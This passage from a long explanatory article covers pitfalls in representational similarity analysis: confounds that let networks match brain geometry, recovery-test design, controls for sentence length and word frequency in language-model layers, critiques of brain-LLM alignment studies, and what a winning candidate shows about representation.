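Removing the patch from the images revealed the problem, because the networks' accuracy then fell to near chance and their match with the monkeys' geometry became weak. Looking at differences within categories, which averaging over categories hides, could also have raised suspicion. The patch is in the same place for every face, so it cannot explain why a brain distinguishes one face from another.

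### Whether planted confounds matter

One could reply that these networks matched the brain only because the researchers designed them to. In two of the experiments, a program searched for patch positions that fitted the target, and natural photographs are unlikely to contain such a cue by chance.

The experiment with hand-placed pixels weakens this reply, because the pixels only had to follow the category hierarchy, and many natural properties roughly do so too. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, and Henderson and colleagues found associations between categories and simple edges. However, the pixels were an artificial cue that predicted the category perfectly, which natural properties seldom do.

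Dujmović and colleagues accept that their simulations cannot show whether such confounds explain any published result. A later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that these confounds probably exist in the image sets researchers use. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues cite findings that the match between networks and brains drops sharply when researchers manipulate the images or show unfamiliar objects. A confound would produce this drop, but it could also occur if the network shares only some of the brain's features.

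Bowers and colleagues also discuss a proposed method to stop networks from learning shortcuts by giving less weight in training to images that a very simple network can already classify. They object that the method would fail if nearly every image contained the shortcut, and that some shortcuts may be too complex for the simple network to learn.

The experiments show that a good match is possible without any shared features, but not how often this happens. A high correlation alone is therefore not enough to infer shared features. Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful when each candidate represents a specific hypothesis, such as similarity in brightness. Their criticism applies mainly to comparisons between two complex systems, such as a brain and a network, where many features could produce the match.

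A comparison can also miss a real similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that networks that do the same job can have very different matrices, because structure irrelevant to the task can dominate the distances. It also finds that removing this structure restores the agreement. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports cases where two networks that compute the same kind of function look less like each other than like a simpler network.

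### When the right candidate is not on the list

Most recovery tests include the true source among the candidates, but real experiments usually do not. Avitan and Golan therefore call success in a recovery test that does "necessary but insufficient".

Suppose that the target reflects a property that nobody has measured, and that this property correlates at 0.50 with the target. It also correlates at 0.80 with the semantic candidate and 0.50 with the perceptual one, which have no other connection with the target. Meaning then correlates with the target at 0.40 and appearance at 0.25. If the two candidates correlate at 0.60, the partial correlation for meaning is:

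(0.40 − 0.25 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.25²)(1 − 0.60²)] = 0.25 / 0.775 = **0.32**

This value equals the partial correlation in the main example, although meaning has no effect here. A recovery test that generated data only from meaning and appearance could succeed every time without revealing the problem.

A gap between the candidates and the noise ceiling can show that something is missing, but not what it is. If the unmeasured property is the only consistent source of the distances, the ceiling is 0.50, and meaning and appearance together reach only 0.40. But the pixel-trained networks came close to the ceiling in the comparison with the ordinary network, so a candidate that reaches it may still be wrong.

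Avitan and Golan describe a study in which Han, Poggio and Cheung left the true network off the list of candidates. When the true network was on the list, a fixed similarity measure related to RSA ranked it first. Without it, the measure did not reliably show whether the data came from a convolutional network or a transformer, two very different architectures.

### Testing one's own design

A researcher can run a recovery test before collecting the main data. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes free software for much of the analysis, including computing cross-validated distances, testing fitted models on new data, and resampling participants and items.

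1. **Fix the analysis.** Use the real items, candidate matrices, controls, distance measure and significance test.
2. **Generate activity from one candidate.** If it comes from features, multiply them by random weights to produce a response in each voxel. If it is only a table of distances, use multidimensional scaling to place the items at points that reproduce those distances, then treat the coordinates as features. Check that the new distances still match the table.
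3. **Add realistic noise.** Simulate the planned number of participants, runs and repetitions. Adjust the noise until participants' matrices correlate with one another about as well as they do in pilot data or a similar published study.
4. **Run the whole analysis** and record the winner.
5. **Repeat with every candidate as the source.** With 1,000 simulations, the margin of error for a recovery rate of 80% is about 2.5 percentage points. With 100, it is about 8.

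A table of sources and winners, called a confusion matrix, shows which mistakes the design tends to produce. These numbers are invented, with 100 simulations for each source:

| True source | Meaning wins | Appearance wins | Contrast wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Appearance | 35 | 61 | 4 |
| Contrast | 3 | 2 | 95 |

The overall recovery rate is 79%, but when meaning wins, it is the true source only 68% of the time (82 of 120). If meaning wins in the real experiment, 68% is the relevant figure, assuming the three sources were equally likely beforehand. When contrast wins, it is the true source 94% of the time.

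It also helps to record how often the winner is significantly better than its rivals. Suppose the data from 20 participants have an average correlation of 0.10 with the true candidate, which correlates at 0.60 with a rival. The rival's average correlation with the data will then be 0.04 lower. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across participants, the true candidate will have the higher average about 96% of the time, but a t-test will find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. If the candidates correlate at 0.90, the average difference falls to 0.01 and its standard deviation to 0.05, and these rates drop to about 81% and 14%.

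Further simulations can test a design for particular weaknesses. To check for undercontrol, researchers can generate data from appearance alone, give the analysis a noisy measure of appearance, and count how often meaning has a significant partial correlation. To test the effect of a missing candidate, they can generate data from one candidate and leave it out of the analysis. If another candidate regularly wins by a significant margin, a significant win in the real experiment is poor evidence that the list of candidates was complete.

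## Separating meaning from simple statistics in artificial networks

Studying a layer of an artificial network avoids some of the difficulties of brain recordings. A network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so the distances between its activation patterns contain no measurement noise. Researchers can record every unit and easily present thousands of words or photographs. They can also run the same inputs through untrained copies of the network with random weights.

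Human ratings are still noisy controls, and statistical significance means less with so many items. Five thousand words form about 12.5 million pairs, so a correlation of 0.01 can be significant even though it accounts for only 0.01% of the variation.

### Why two random networks look alike

Two photographs with nearly identical pixels usually produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. Two networks can therefore have similar geometries simply because they processed the same photographs.

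Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with two pairs of ResNet-18 image-recognition networks. They made one pair random by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained network. The other pair was the trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each pair, they compared the first layers' responses to 20 photographs using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares tables of similarities and equals 1 when two geometries match apart from rotation and scale.

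The two random networks scored 0.99, while the two trained ones scored only 0.95. To correct for this, the researchers calculated the similarities between the photographs themselves, K⁰, and subtracted a multiple of them from each network's similarity matrix, K:

corrected K = K − αK⁰

They chose α to minimize the sum of squares of the remaining entries, then compared the two corrected matrices. The method is close to a partial correlation that controls for input similarity.

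| Pair of networks | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained network and its retrained copy | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The correction puts the pairs in the expected order. But the random networks still score 0.43, so a score above zero does not show that two networks have learned anything in common.

In a larger test, the researchers compared the original network with 50 others they had trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They counted how often a trained pair was significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. When they made the random networks by adding noise, RSA detected 18% of the trained pairs in the first of eight blocks of layers and none in the second. With the correction, RSA detected all of them in both blocks, but still none in the other six. The correction for CKA worked as far as the fourth block.

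This pattern could arise because networks with different training actually differ in their later layers, or because the correction works less well for those layers. Cui and colleagues found that adding nonlinear terms for input similarity improved the regression slightly in deeper layers, but they kept the linear version for simplicity. The correction could also remove too much. If photographs of ships share blue backgrounds, subtracting pixel similarity removes part of the difference between ships and dogs.

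### Using an untrained copy

With an untrained copy of the network, a researcher can measure the effect of the input without assuming that the effect is linear. The researcher can test the copy against the semantic candidate, or use the copy's distance matrix as a control.

Suppose the semantic candidate correlates at 0.30 with a trained layer and at 0.15 with the same layer of an untrained copy. The second correlation shows that the items' surface properties already carry some semantic structure. If the two layers correlate at 0.40, controlling for the untrained one gives a partial correlation of (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.15) / √[(1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.15²)] = 0.26. Most of the trained layer's correlation with the semantic candidate therefore remains after linearly controlling for the untrained layer.

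One random set of weights may be unusual, so testing several is better. Including the network's own starting weights also helps, because training may not erase them completely. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, applied RSA to saved versions of two language models, 153 of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They studied the embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. The embeddings of the most frequent words kept no resemblance to their random starting geometry, but those of rarer words still resembled it late in training. Two rare words may therefore be close together in a layer partly by chance.

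### Rivals to meaning in text

With text, the main rivals to meaning are:

| Rival | Candidate distance | How it could imitate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Difference in log frequency | Technical topics use rarer words |
| Sentence length | Difference in number of words | Sentences on one topic may be longer |
| Position | Difference in place within a passage | Passages often introduce information in a similar order |
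| Shared words | 1 minus the proportion of words in common | Sentences about one topic reuse its vocabulary |
| Co-occurrence | Distance between static embeddings | Related words appear in similar company |
| Grammar | 0 for the same sequence of parts of speech, otherwise 1 | Recipes and news reports favour different constructions |
| Next word | 0 if the same word is likely to follow, otherwise 1 | Similar contexts often have similar continuations |

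Static embeddings, such as Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText, give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. A language model instead adjusts its representation of each word to the context.

Word frequency needs particular attention because it can shape a geometry even after semantic structure has settled. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the embeddings' correlations with human ratings of word similarity levelled off by about 15% of the way through training, but words of similar frequency continued to move closer together.

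The last row of the table reflects how language models learn. They are trained to predict the next word, so two contexts may have similar activations because the same word follows both. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) could separate this effect from similarity in meaning because it studied artificial languages whose meanings the researchers had defined. It reports that geometry based on the next word was generally strongest near the output, while semantic structure could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

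### How sentence length enters the distances

Sentence length can affect the distances in ways that a simple control misses. A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers must combine these vectors before comparing sentences.

Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens and an individual part unrelated to any other, and each part has a squared length of 1. If the researcher adds up the vectors, two sentences with n₁ and n₂ tokens have an expected squared distance of:

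(n₁ − n₂)² + n₁ + n₂

This is 10 for two five-token sentences, but 250 for a five-token sentence and a twenty-token sentence. The geometry would mostly reflect length even though nothing in the example represents meaning.

Averaging the vectors cancels the common part, which leaves an expected squared distance of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. This is 0.4 for two five-token sentences and 0.1 for two twenty-token sentences, so short sentences still look more distinct from one another. Cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the vectors, has the same problem, since it would be about 0.17 for the short pair and 0.05 for the long one.

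A control matrix of length differences contains zero for both pairs, so it cannot account for this effect. Adding a second matrix with values 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ would help. Choosing sentences of equal length avoids the problem altogether.

### Testing layers against word associations

Co-occurrence is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from meaning. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that it can produce structures in language models such as a circle of months or a map of cities. If the names of nearby months appear together more often than those of distant ones, a model that learns only these frequencies will place the months in a circle. The researchers prove this for word embeddings and find that their predictions also hold in larger models.

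In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 common nouns to compare the layers of eight language models with several possible explanations. These included one from FastText, one from BERT, and the average geometry of the other seven models.

The researchers also tested which words each model treated as related. In a forced-choice task, the model received a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. After 313 trials, the noun had been compared with every other word on the list. In a free-association task, the model listed five words it associated with a noun. Together the two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials. The table gives each candidate's average correlation with the models' internal similarities, across all layers.

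| Candidate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

FastText alone accounts for only 4% of the variation, so its word associations as they stand explain these layers poorly. The researchers then predicted similarities between words not used to fit the regression. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variation, and adding the model's own choices and associations raised this to 58.7%.

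The high agreement between models does not prove that they are organised by meaning. They all learned from large amounts of text and processed the same nouns, so they could also share a sensitivity to spelling or frequency. The regression had no separate terms for either. The correlation with forced choices rose from 0.37 for the least frequent third of words to 0.47 for the most frequent third.

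The results also depended on how the researchers obtained a vector for each word. When a prompt focused on the word itself, for instance by asking what it meant, the match with forced choices was strongest about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged the word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the match was strongest at about 72%. A claim that meaning is strongest in the middle layers may therefore hold for only some prompts.

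*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested concreteness, the extent to which a word refers to something people can perceive, while controlling for frequency, length and spelling. Static embeddings reflected concreteness more strongly, with partial correlations of 0.30 for FastText and 0.29 for Word2Vec, than models that use context, with 0.17 and 0.22 for two sizes of BERT and 0.06 for GPT-2. The effect was reliable in every model except GPT-2, so frequency, length and spelling did not account for it in most of the models.

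### When a fitted test favours the static embeddings

Static embeddings do much better when a researcher can reweight their features. Several published tests had used a linear regression or classifier to predict a property from a language model's activations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated these tests by applying the same kind of analysis to static embeddings.

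Static embeddings of about 39,600 place names predicted latitude and longitude with an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that the original study reported for Llama-2. Much of Llama-2's lead came from placing cities in the right country, and none of the representations ordered places well within a country.

A static vector for a name cannot distinguish two places that share it. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, built from the words around links to each article. These vectors matched the language model Pythia-2.8B at predicting coordinates and Llama-2-7B at predicting historical figures' years of death.

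Leaving an emotion's name out of a story did not remove the words associated with it. A story about grief can mention funerals and tears without containing the word "grief". In one test, a classifier had to recognise twelve emotions in stories that never named them. Using averaged static embeddings, it scored a story about the right emotion higher than a story about another emotion 84–88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

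These tests measure whether a representation contains a property, which is a weaker requirement than having a geometry organised by it. They also require deciding what counts as a rival explanation. Lu and Golomb used Word2Vec to represent meaning in their EEG study, whereas Barenholtz uses it to represent word associations that might be mistaken for something deeper. Both uses are reasonable because they suit different claims. Static embeddings are a necessary control when the claim is that a layer represents something beyond fixed word associations. If the claim is that the layer places related words together, the embeddings are evidence for what "related" means, and controlling for them removes part of the effect.

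### Sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning

Matched sentences can test for meaning that no list of words captures. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used them to test DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 sentences and paired each with another that had the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, they paired "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also wrote a paraphrase of each sentence.

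For each original sentence, the researchers found the most similar other original and checked whether the partners of these two sentences were also close to each other. They then repeated the test in the opposite direction. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means the expected neighbour ranks about 300th on average.

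Sentences with matching grammar scored above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of the last few tokens end to end. Averaging those vectors, which discards word order, lowered the score but left it above 0.4. For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and averaging raised it. Randomly paired sentences scored zero throughout. Using only joined vectors could therefore make grammar look more important than using only averages would.

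Shared words might explain some of the paraphrase result. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" both contain "the", "rules" and "must". The researchers represented each paraphrase by its last three tokens, and in later layers these tokens can carry information about words from earlier in the sentence. The score could therefore rise with depth even if the model only accumulated information about which words appeared. Translations are a better test because they share few words, and earlier work by the same group found a similar rise for them.

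Acevedo and colleagues also averaged each sentence's translations into six languages and removed that average's direction from the sentence's vector. This reduced the match between paraphrases but hardly affected the match in grammar. Removing an average of grammatically matched sentences had a larger effect on meaning, so grammar and meaning are only partly separate.

### What untrained language models share with the brain

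Showing that a layer is organised by meaning does not show that meaning explains its resemblance to the brain. A layer could contain detailed semantic structure and still predict brain activity mainly because it also encodes sentence length. Most studies of this resemblance use regression on activations instead of RSA, but the same competing explanations apply.

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. Untrained models also did surprisingly well, which some researchers took as a sign that the architecture itself resembles the brain. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined those data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They concentrated on scans from two experiments, with 384 and 243 sentences, in which people read short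 passages one sentence at a time.

They predicted the scans from sentence length, sentence position, the activations of untrained GPT-2 XL, and every combination of the three. Length and position together predicted the scans best in both experiments. Adding the untrained model did not improve the predictions, and it made no significant difference in any voxel after correction for multiple tests.

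The researchers also explained how sentence length and position enter an untrained network. One of the network's operations turns values centred on zero into values with a positive average, which gives all tokens a common part. When the tokens are added up, this part grows with the length of the sentence, as in the earlier example. The network also adds a random vector for each position in the text. These vectors are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position have similar activations.

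Length, position and static embeddings also accounted for most of the trained model's fit. Information about word senses and sentence structure added a small amount.

Feghhi and colleagues found another problem with earlier studies, which had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both. Because brain activity changes slowly, a model can score higher by treating neighbouring sentences as similar. A set of features that encoded only this similarity predicted the scans better than GPT-2 XL did. Keeping whole passages together reversed the ranking of the model's layers, with scores under the two methods correlating at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

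### How far the result extends

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to all three sets of recordings from the 2021 study. Position and word rate (how many words occur in a given time) accounted for over 98% of the untrained model's fit in each set. The next table shows how much of the trained model's fit simple features could explain.

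| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Scans during reading of passages | Position, word rate, GloVe | Over 85% |
| Electrodes during reading of sentences | Position, word rate | Over 80% |
| Scans during listening to stories | Position, word rate | Nearly 100% |

These percentages measure overlap, so they do not show that position and word rate cause the brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues point out that position may itself correlate with linguistic content, for example when many sentences have a similar structure. In the first row, GloVe also carries information about word meaning. The data support the conclusion that these recordings are poorly suited to showing which properties of language a model shares with the brain. The researchers limit their criticism to the three datasets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had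 split the data at random.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether context matters once the test is sound. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, they used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and kept each section of the story entirely in either the training or the test set. FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as multilingual BERT in all three languages.

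FastText and BERT differ in much more than their use of context, so the researchers also compared BERT's last layer with its own input embeddings. In the English data, the last layer explained unique variance in 46 of 416 brain regions, while the input embeddings did so in none. Context therefore added some explanatory power, but BERT still had no overall advantage over FastText.

BERT's geometry changed steadily from layer to layer, yet its layers predicted brain activity about equally well. A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence for any particular geometry. The scores were highest in the primary auditory cortex, where sound and word rate are obvious alternative explanations to meaning.

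The match sometimes remains after controlling for those alternatives. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) measured how much each word contributed to a model's prediction of the next one. These contributions explained brain activity that sound and word rate did not. However, contributions from the model's final layer mostly reflected word position, so a feature can pass one set of controls and still fit brain activity because of another simple property.

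### Evidence that simple features are not enough

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using the 243-sentence experiment that Feghhi and colleagues had criticised. Setting the position vectors of 19 language models to zero lowered their scores by up to 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling. Three models with a similar architecture, trained on proteins instead of text, showed no match with the brain.

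Scores may have fallen because position had produced the match directly, or because removing it disrupted everything else in models that had learned to rely on it, including their representation of meaning. The protein result makes it less likely that architecture alone explains the match. But the protein models had never learned any English words, so their result cannot separate sentence meaning from word associations.

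*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* provides better evidence against static embeddings, at least for human judgments. The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects, along with examples of other descriptions paired with the words they defined. They then used the model's activations to represent the concepts.

| Human judgments | LLaMA3-70B | Sense embeddings | FastText |
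|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three objects (accuracy) | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% |

Guessing would score 33% on the second task. Sense embeddings, which have a separate vector for each meaning of a word, closed most of the gap on that task, suggesting that much of FastText's disadvantage came from ambiguous words. The language model also received a whole description, so some of its lead may come from the additional text. The study also reports a close match with brain activity. Its items were separate concepts, so the position of a sentence in a passage could not have produced the agreement with human judgments.

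Two recent brain studies disagree. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) split the activations of a middle layer of GPT-2 XL into many features and sorted them by type. Together, the features explained 9.2% of the variation in brain activity. Semantic features uniquely explained 4.8%, about half of the total, and lexical features explained nothing. This is evidence against a purely lexical account, although a feature with a semantic label may also vary with length or position. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, found that none of the language-model representations tested met stricter criteria, because the controls could explain the apparent matches.

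### A minimum set of controls

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used RSA to compare small GPT models with brain activity during language learning. Every regression included three control matrices: one from an untrained GPT, one for sentence length and one for the experimental block in which each item appeared. These controls are a practical starting point, but a claim that a layer is organised by meaning needs a few more.

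- Run the whole analysis on several untrained copies, then repeat it on the trained network with their geometry as a control.
- Control for length, position, word frequency and shared words. For length, include 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ as well as the difference, or use sentences of equal length.
- Test static embeddings of exactly the same text, combined in the same way as the network's activations. State whether the claim is that the layer reflects word associations or that it goes beyond them.
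- Include items that separate meaning from its rivals, such as translations with few words in common, and sentences with the same words or grammar but different meanings. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" share every word.
- Replace the semantic categories with random groups of the same sizes, as Papadimitriou and Prince did with classes of verbs, to see what correlation any grouping would produce.
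- Report the results for every layer, for more than one prompt or way of combining tokens, and for more than one distance measure. If the claim concerns the best layer, choose it using one set of items and test it on another.
- If the claim extends to the brain, keep whole passages or stories out of the training data, and add word rate and, for speech, sound to the controls.

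## What a winning explanation shows about content

Suppose a study has passed every check so far. The semantic candidate explains part of a layer's geometry that appearance, contrast and sentence length do not, the controls are reliable, and the result holds for new items. The content attribution then rests on a short argument:

1. The semantic candidate has unique variance in the target matrix.
2. Therefore, the geometry has semantic structure beyond what the measured rivals explain.
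3. Therefore, the activations represent meaning.

Noisy controls weaken the inference from step 1 to step 2, and overcontrol can make step 1 look false when it is true. The inference from step 2 to step 3 has other problems. Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, points out that "representational" in "representational geometry" is a mathematical term. A point in a space of activity patterns is a representation in the psychological sense only if the pattern has a function in the system, other processes use it, and it can be wrong, as when someone mistakes a rope for a snake.

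### Features that matter but explain little variance

One objection to step 3 is that the variance a feature explains is a poor guide to how much the system uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes small networks trained to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly for new lists, and computed both answers in the same way from their last hidden layer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations and the hard one only about 5%.

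RSA can exaggerate this imbalance. Suppose the total variance is 1 and the two features affect the activations in perpendicular directions. Changing the easy feature then adds 2.0 to the squared distance between two lists, while changing the hard one adds 0.2. Variance depends on the square of these amounts, so the easy feature contributes 100 times as much variation to the squared distances as the hard one. The hard candidate can explain at most 1% of the variation in squared distances, so a researcher might dismiss it even though the network outputs the feature without error.

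The imbalance has two main causes. First, networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to keep a larger share of the variance. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that produce different activations. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its inputs, the imbalance disappeared.

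No simple correction would work for all networks, because the easier feature does not always dominate. In one test with images, colour accounted for more of the variance in activations than shape did in ordinary convolutional networks. Shape accounted for more in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, although both kinds of network learned colour faster.

The same problem affects the noise ceiling. If two people's brains compute a feature in incompatible ways, the feature may not appear in the structure they share. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a model could then reach the ceiling without including that feature.

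A feature can also explain variance without being useful. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) added hidden units with zero outgoing weights to trained networks. These units can respond to anything, including meaning, and they change the geometry without affecting the output.

Still, the network did use the dominant feature in the experiment with lists. The objection is therefore strongest against negative and comparative conclusions, such as that a layer does not represent meaning, or that appearance matters twice as much because it explains twice the unique variance.

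### The same function with different geometries

A second objection to step 3 is that two systems can do the same job with different geometries. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The first neuron's preferred direction, φ, can be any angle.

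| Preferred directions | Responses to 0° | Responses to 90° | Squared distance, 0° to 90° | Squared distance, 0° to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |

We measure the similarity of two stimuli by multiplying each neuron's responses to them and adding up the products. For stimuli 90 degrees apart, this gives sin φ × cos φ, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

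Suppose a candidate structure counts the 90-degree steps between four stimuli, with 1 for neighbours and 2 for opposites. It correlates perfectly with the squared distances in the second row. In the first row all the distances are equal, so it has no variation to explain. In both cases, though, a weighted sum of the four responses can recover the direction exactly if the weights suit the starting angle.

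The effect shrinks as the number of neurons grows. With equally broad tuning and n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity (rescaled so that identical patterns score 1) varies by (2/n) × tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for 16. The effect can remain large in bigger populations if each neuron responds to a narrow range of directions, or if training leaves many neurons with the same preferred direction. In one simulation, the preferred directions of 15 neurons gradually converged on four.

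Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two rotations correlated at 0.76 with the size of the offset in the units' preferred angles, but the offset had no clear relationship with reconstruction quality. The equivalence holds only for tasks in which all directions matter equally, so the starting angle could matter if, say, vertical lines had a special meaning.

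In a linear network with one hidden layer, the geometry is even less constrained. Suppose one hidden unit's activation depends on an item's meaning and another's depends on its colour. If two items differ by Δm in the first unit and Δc in the second, the squared distance between them is Δm² + Δc². Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same but changes the squared distance to 100Δm² + Δc². Rescaling the second unit instead gives Δm² + 100Δc². Variance partitioning would attribute the distances mostly to meaning in one network and mostly to colour in the other, although both compute the same function.

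A network's first layer can mix the hidden units in any way that the next layer can undo. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's activations for items from a hierarchy of categories in the shape of an elephant while keeping its outputs correct. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they reshaped the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing how the network classified any training image.

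The elephants, like the networks with planted pixels, had to be built deliberately, and some pressures in training discourage such arrangements. Braun and colleagues prove that resistance to noise in the weights forces a linear network's geometry to reflect its task, while good performance on new data and resistance to input noise do not. If the weight noise is scaled suitably, the extra error it causes is proportional to the total squared hidden activations plus the total squared outgoing weights. For a unit where both totals are 1, the sum is 2. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the sum to 100.01.

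Networks that minimise this sum all have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. In the hierarchy task, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar activations. Geometry is therefore better evidence about function when training favours small weights and activations, but researchers need to check whether it does in the system they are studying.

Another response is to separate content from geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if, once we know one, the other gives no further information about the input. By that definition the two sets of direction neurons are equivalent, since either set reveals the direction exactly. But a thoroughly scrambled copy of the activations would also count as equivalent if someone could in principle unscramble it. Lampinen and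 colleagues give a real example, homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. It is too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why brains and networks tend to have more readable activations.

### Properties that always occur together

Even if the activations represent something, it may not be what the winning candidate describes. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a brain response that seems to represent the ripeness of apples. If all the red apples in the study are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, colour and ripeness can't be separated, just as shape and category couldn't be for the dog, cat, bus and van. The argument then fails at step 1 if colour is among the candidates. If colour is left out, steps 1 and 2 can both be true while step 3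 is false.

Adding green apples that are ripe would solve this problem, but some properties are harder to separate. The number of dots in a cloud equals its area multiplied by its density, so holding area and density fixed also fixes the number. No regression can then test for an effect of number, because no variation is left.

Researchers can instead use stimuli that lack the rival properties. Pohl and colleagues cite work on neurons that respond to both the number of dots in a cloud and the number of tones in a sequence. Tones do not cover an area, so area cannot explain both responses. Other studies found that responses in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, also changed with the size of the stimulus. Some of these neurons may therefore represent number and others a mixture of quantities.

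### What another neuron could read

A partial defence of the argument is that distances determine what information the rest of the system can easily use. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, consider a readout neuron that computes a weighted sum of other neurons' activity. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong for every neuron and item, the distance matrix determines how accurately such a neuron could distinguish any two items, or recover any feature.

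The invented target for snake, rope, tortoise and helmet shows how this works. Treat its entries as squared distances. We can then calculate the squared distance between the average patterns for any two pairs:

- animals and objects: 0.575;
- long and domed items: 0.275;
- snake and helmet, compared with rope and tortoise: 0.075.

With equal noise, a readout neuron could distinguish animals from objects most reliably. It could also distinguish long items from domed ones and, less reliably, two groups that have nothing obvious in common. Geometry thus shows which distinctions would be easy to use, but not which ones the system uses. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that researchers often call information "explicit" when a readout neuron could extract it, and tacitly assume that other neurons do extract it.

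Researchers also disagree about whether easy access should matter. Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of requiring a simple code in advance, because even single neurons perform nonlinear calculations. They think experiments should determine how complex the brain's codes are.

Lampinen and colleagues adopt a pragmatic view of representation, in which researchers must be able to decode the information reliably and changing the activity must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. On this view, a winning semantic candidate supports the first requirement, and step 3 needs only an added causal test.

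### Four tests for representation

Pohl and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence that neuroscientists look for. Here, s is the feature, n is another property and r is the neural response. H measures how much something varies, in bits, and I measures how much information one thing gives about another.

| Test | What it requires | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The response reveals the feature | I(s; r) / H(s) |
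| Specificity | The feature accounts for most of the variation in the response | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | With the feature fixed, the response does not depend on the other property | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) |
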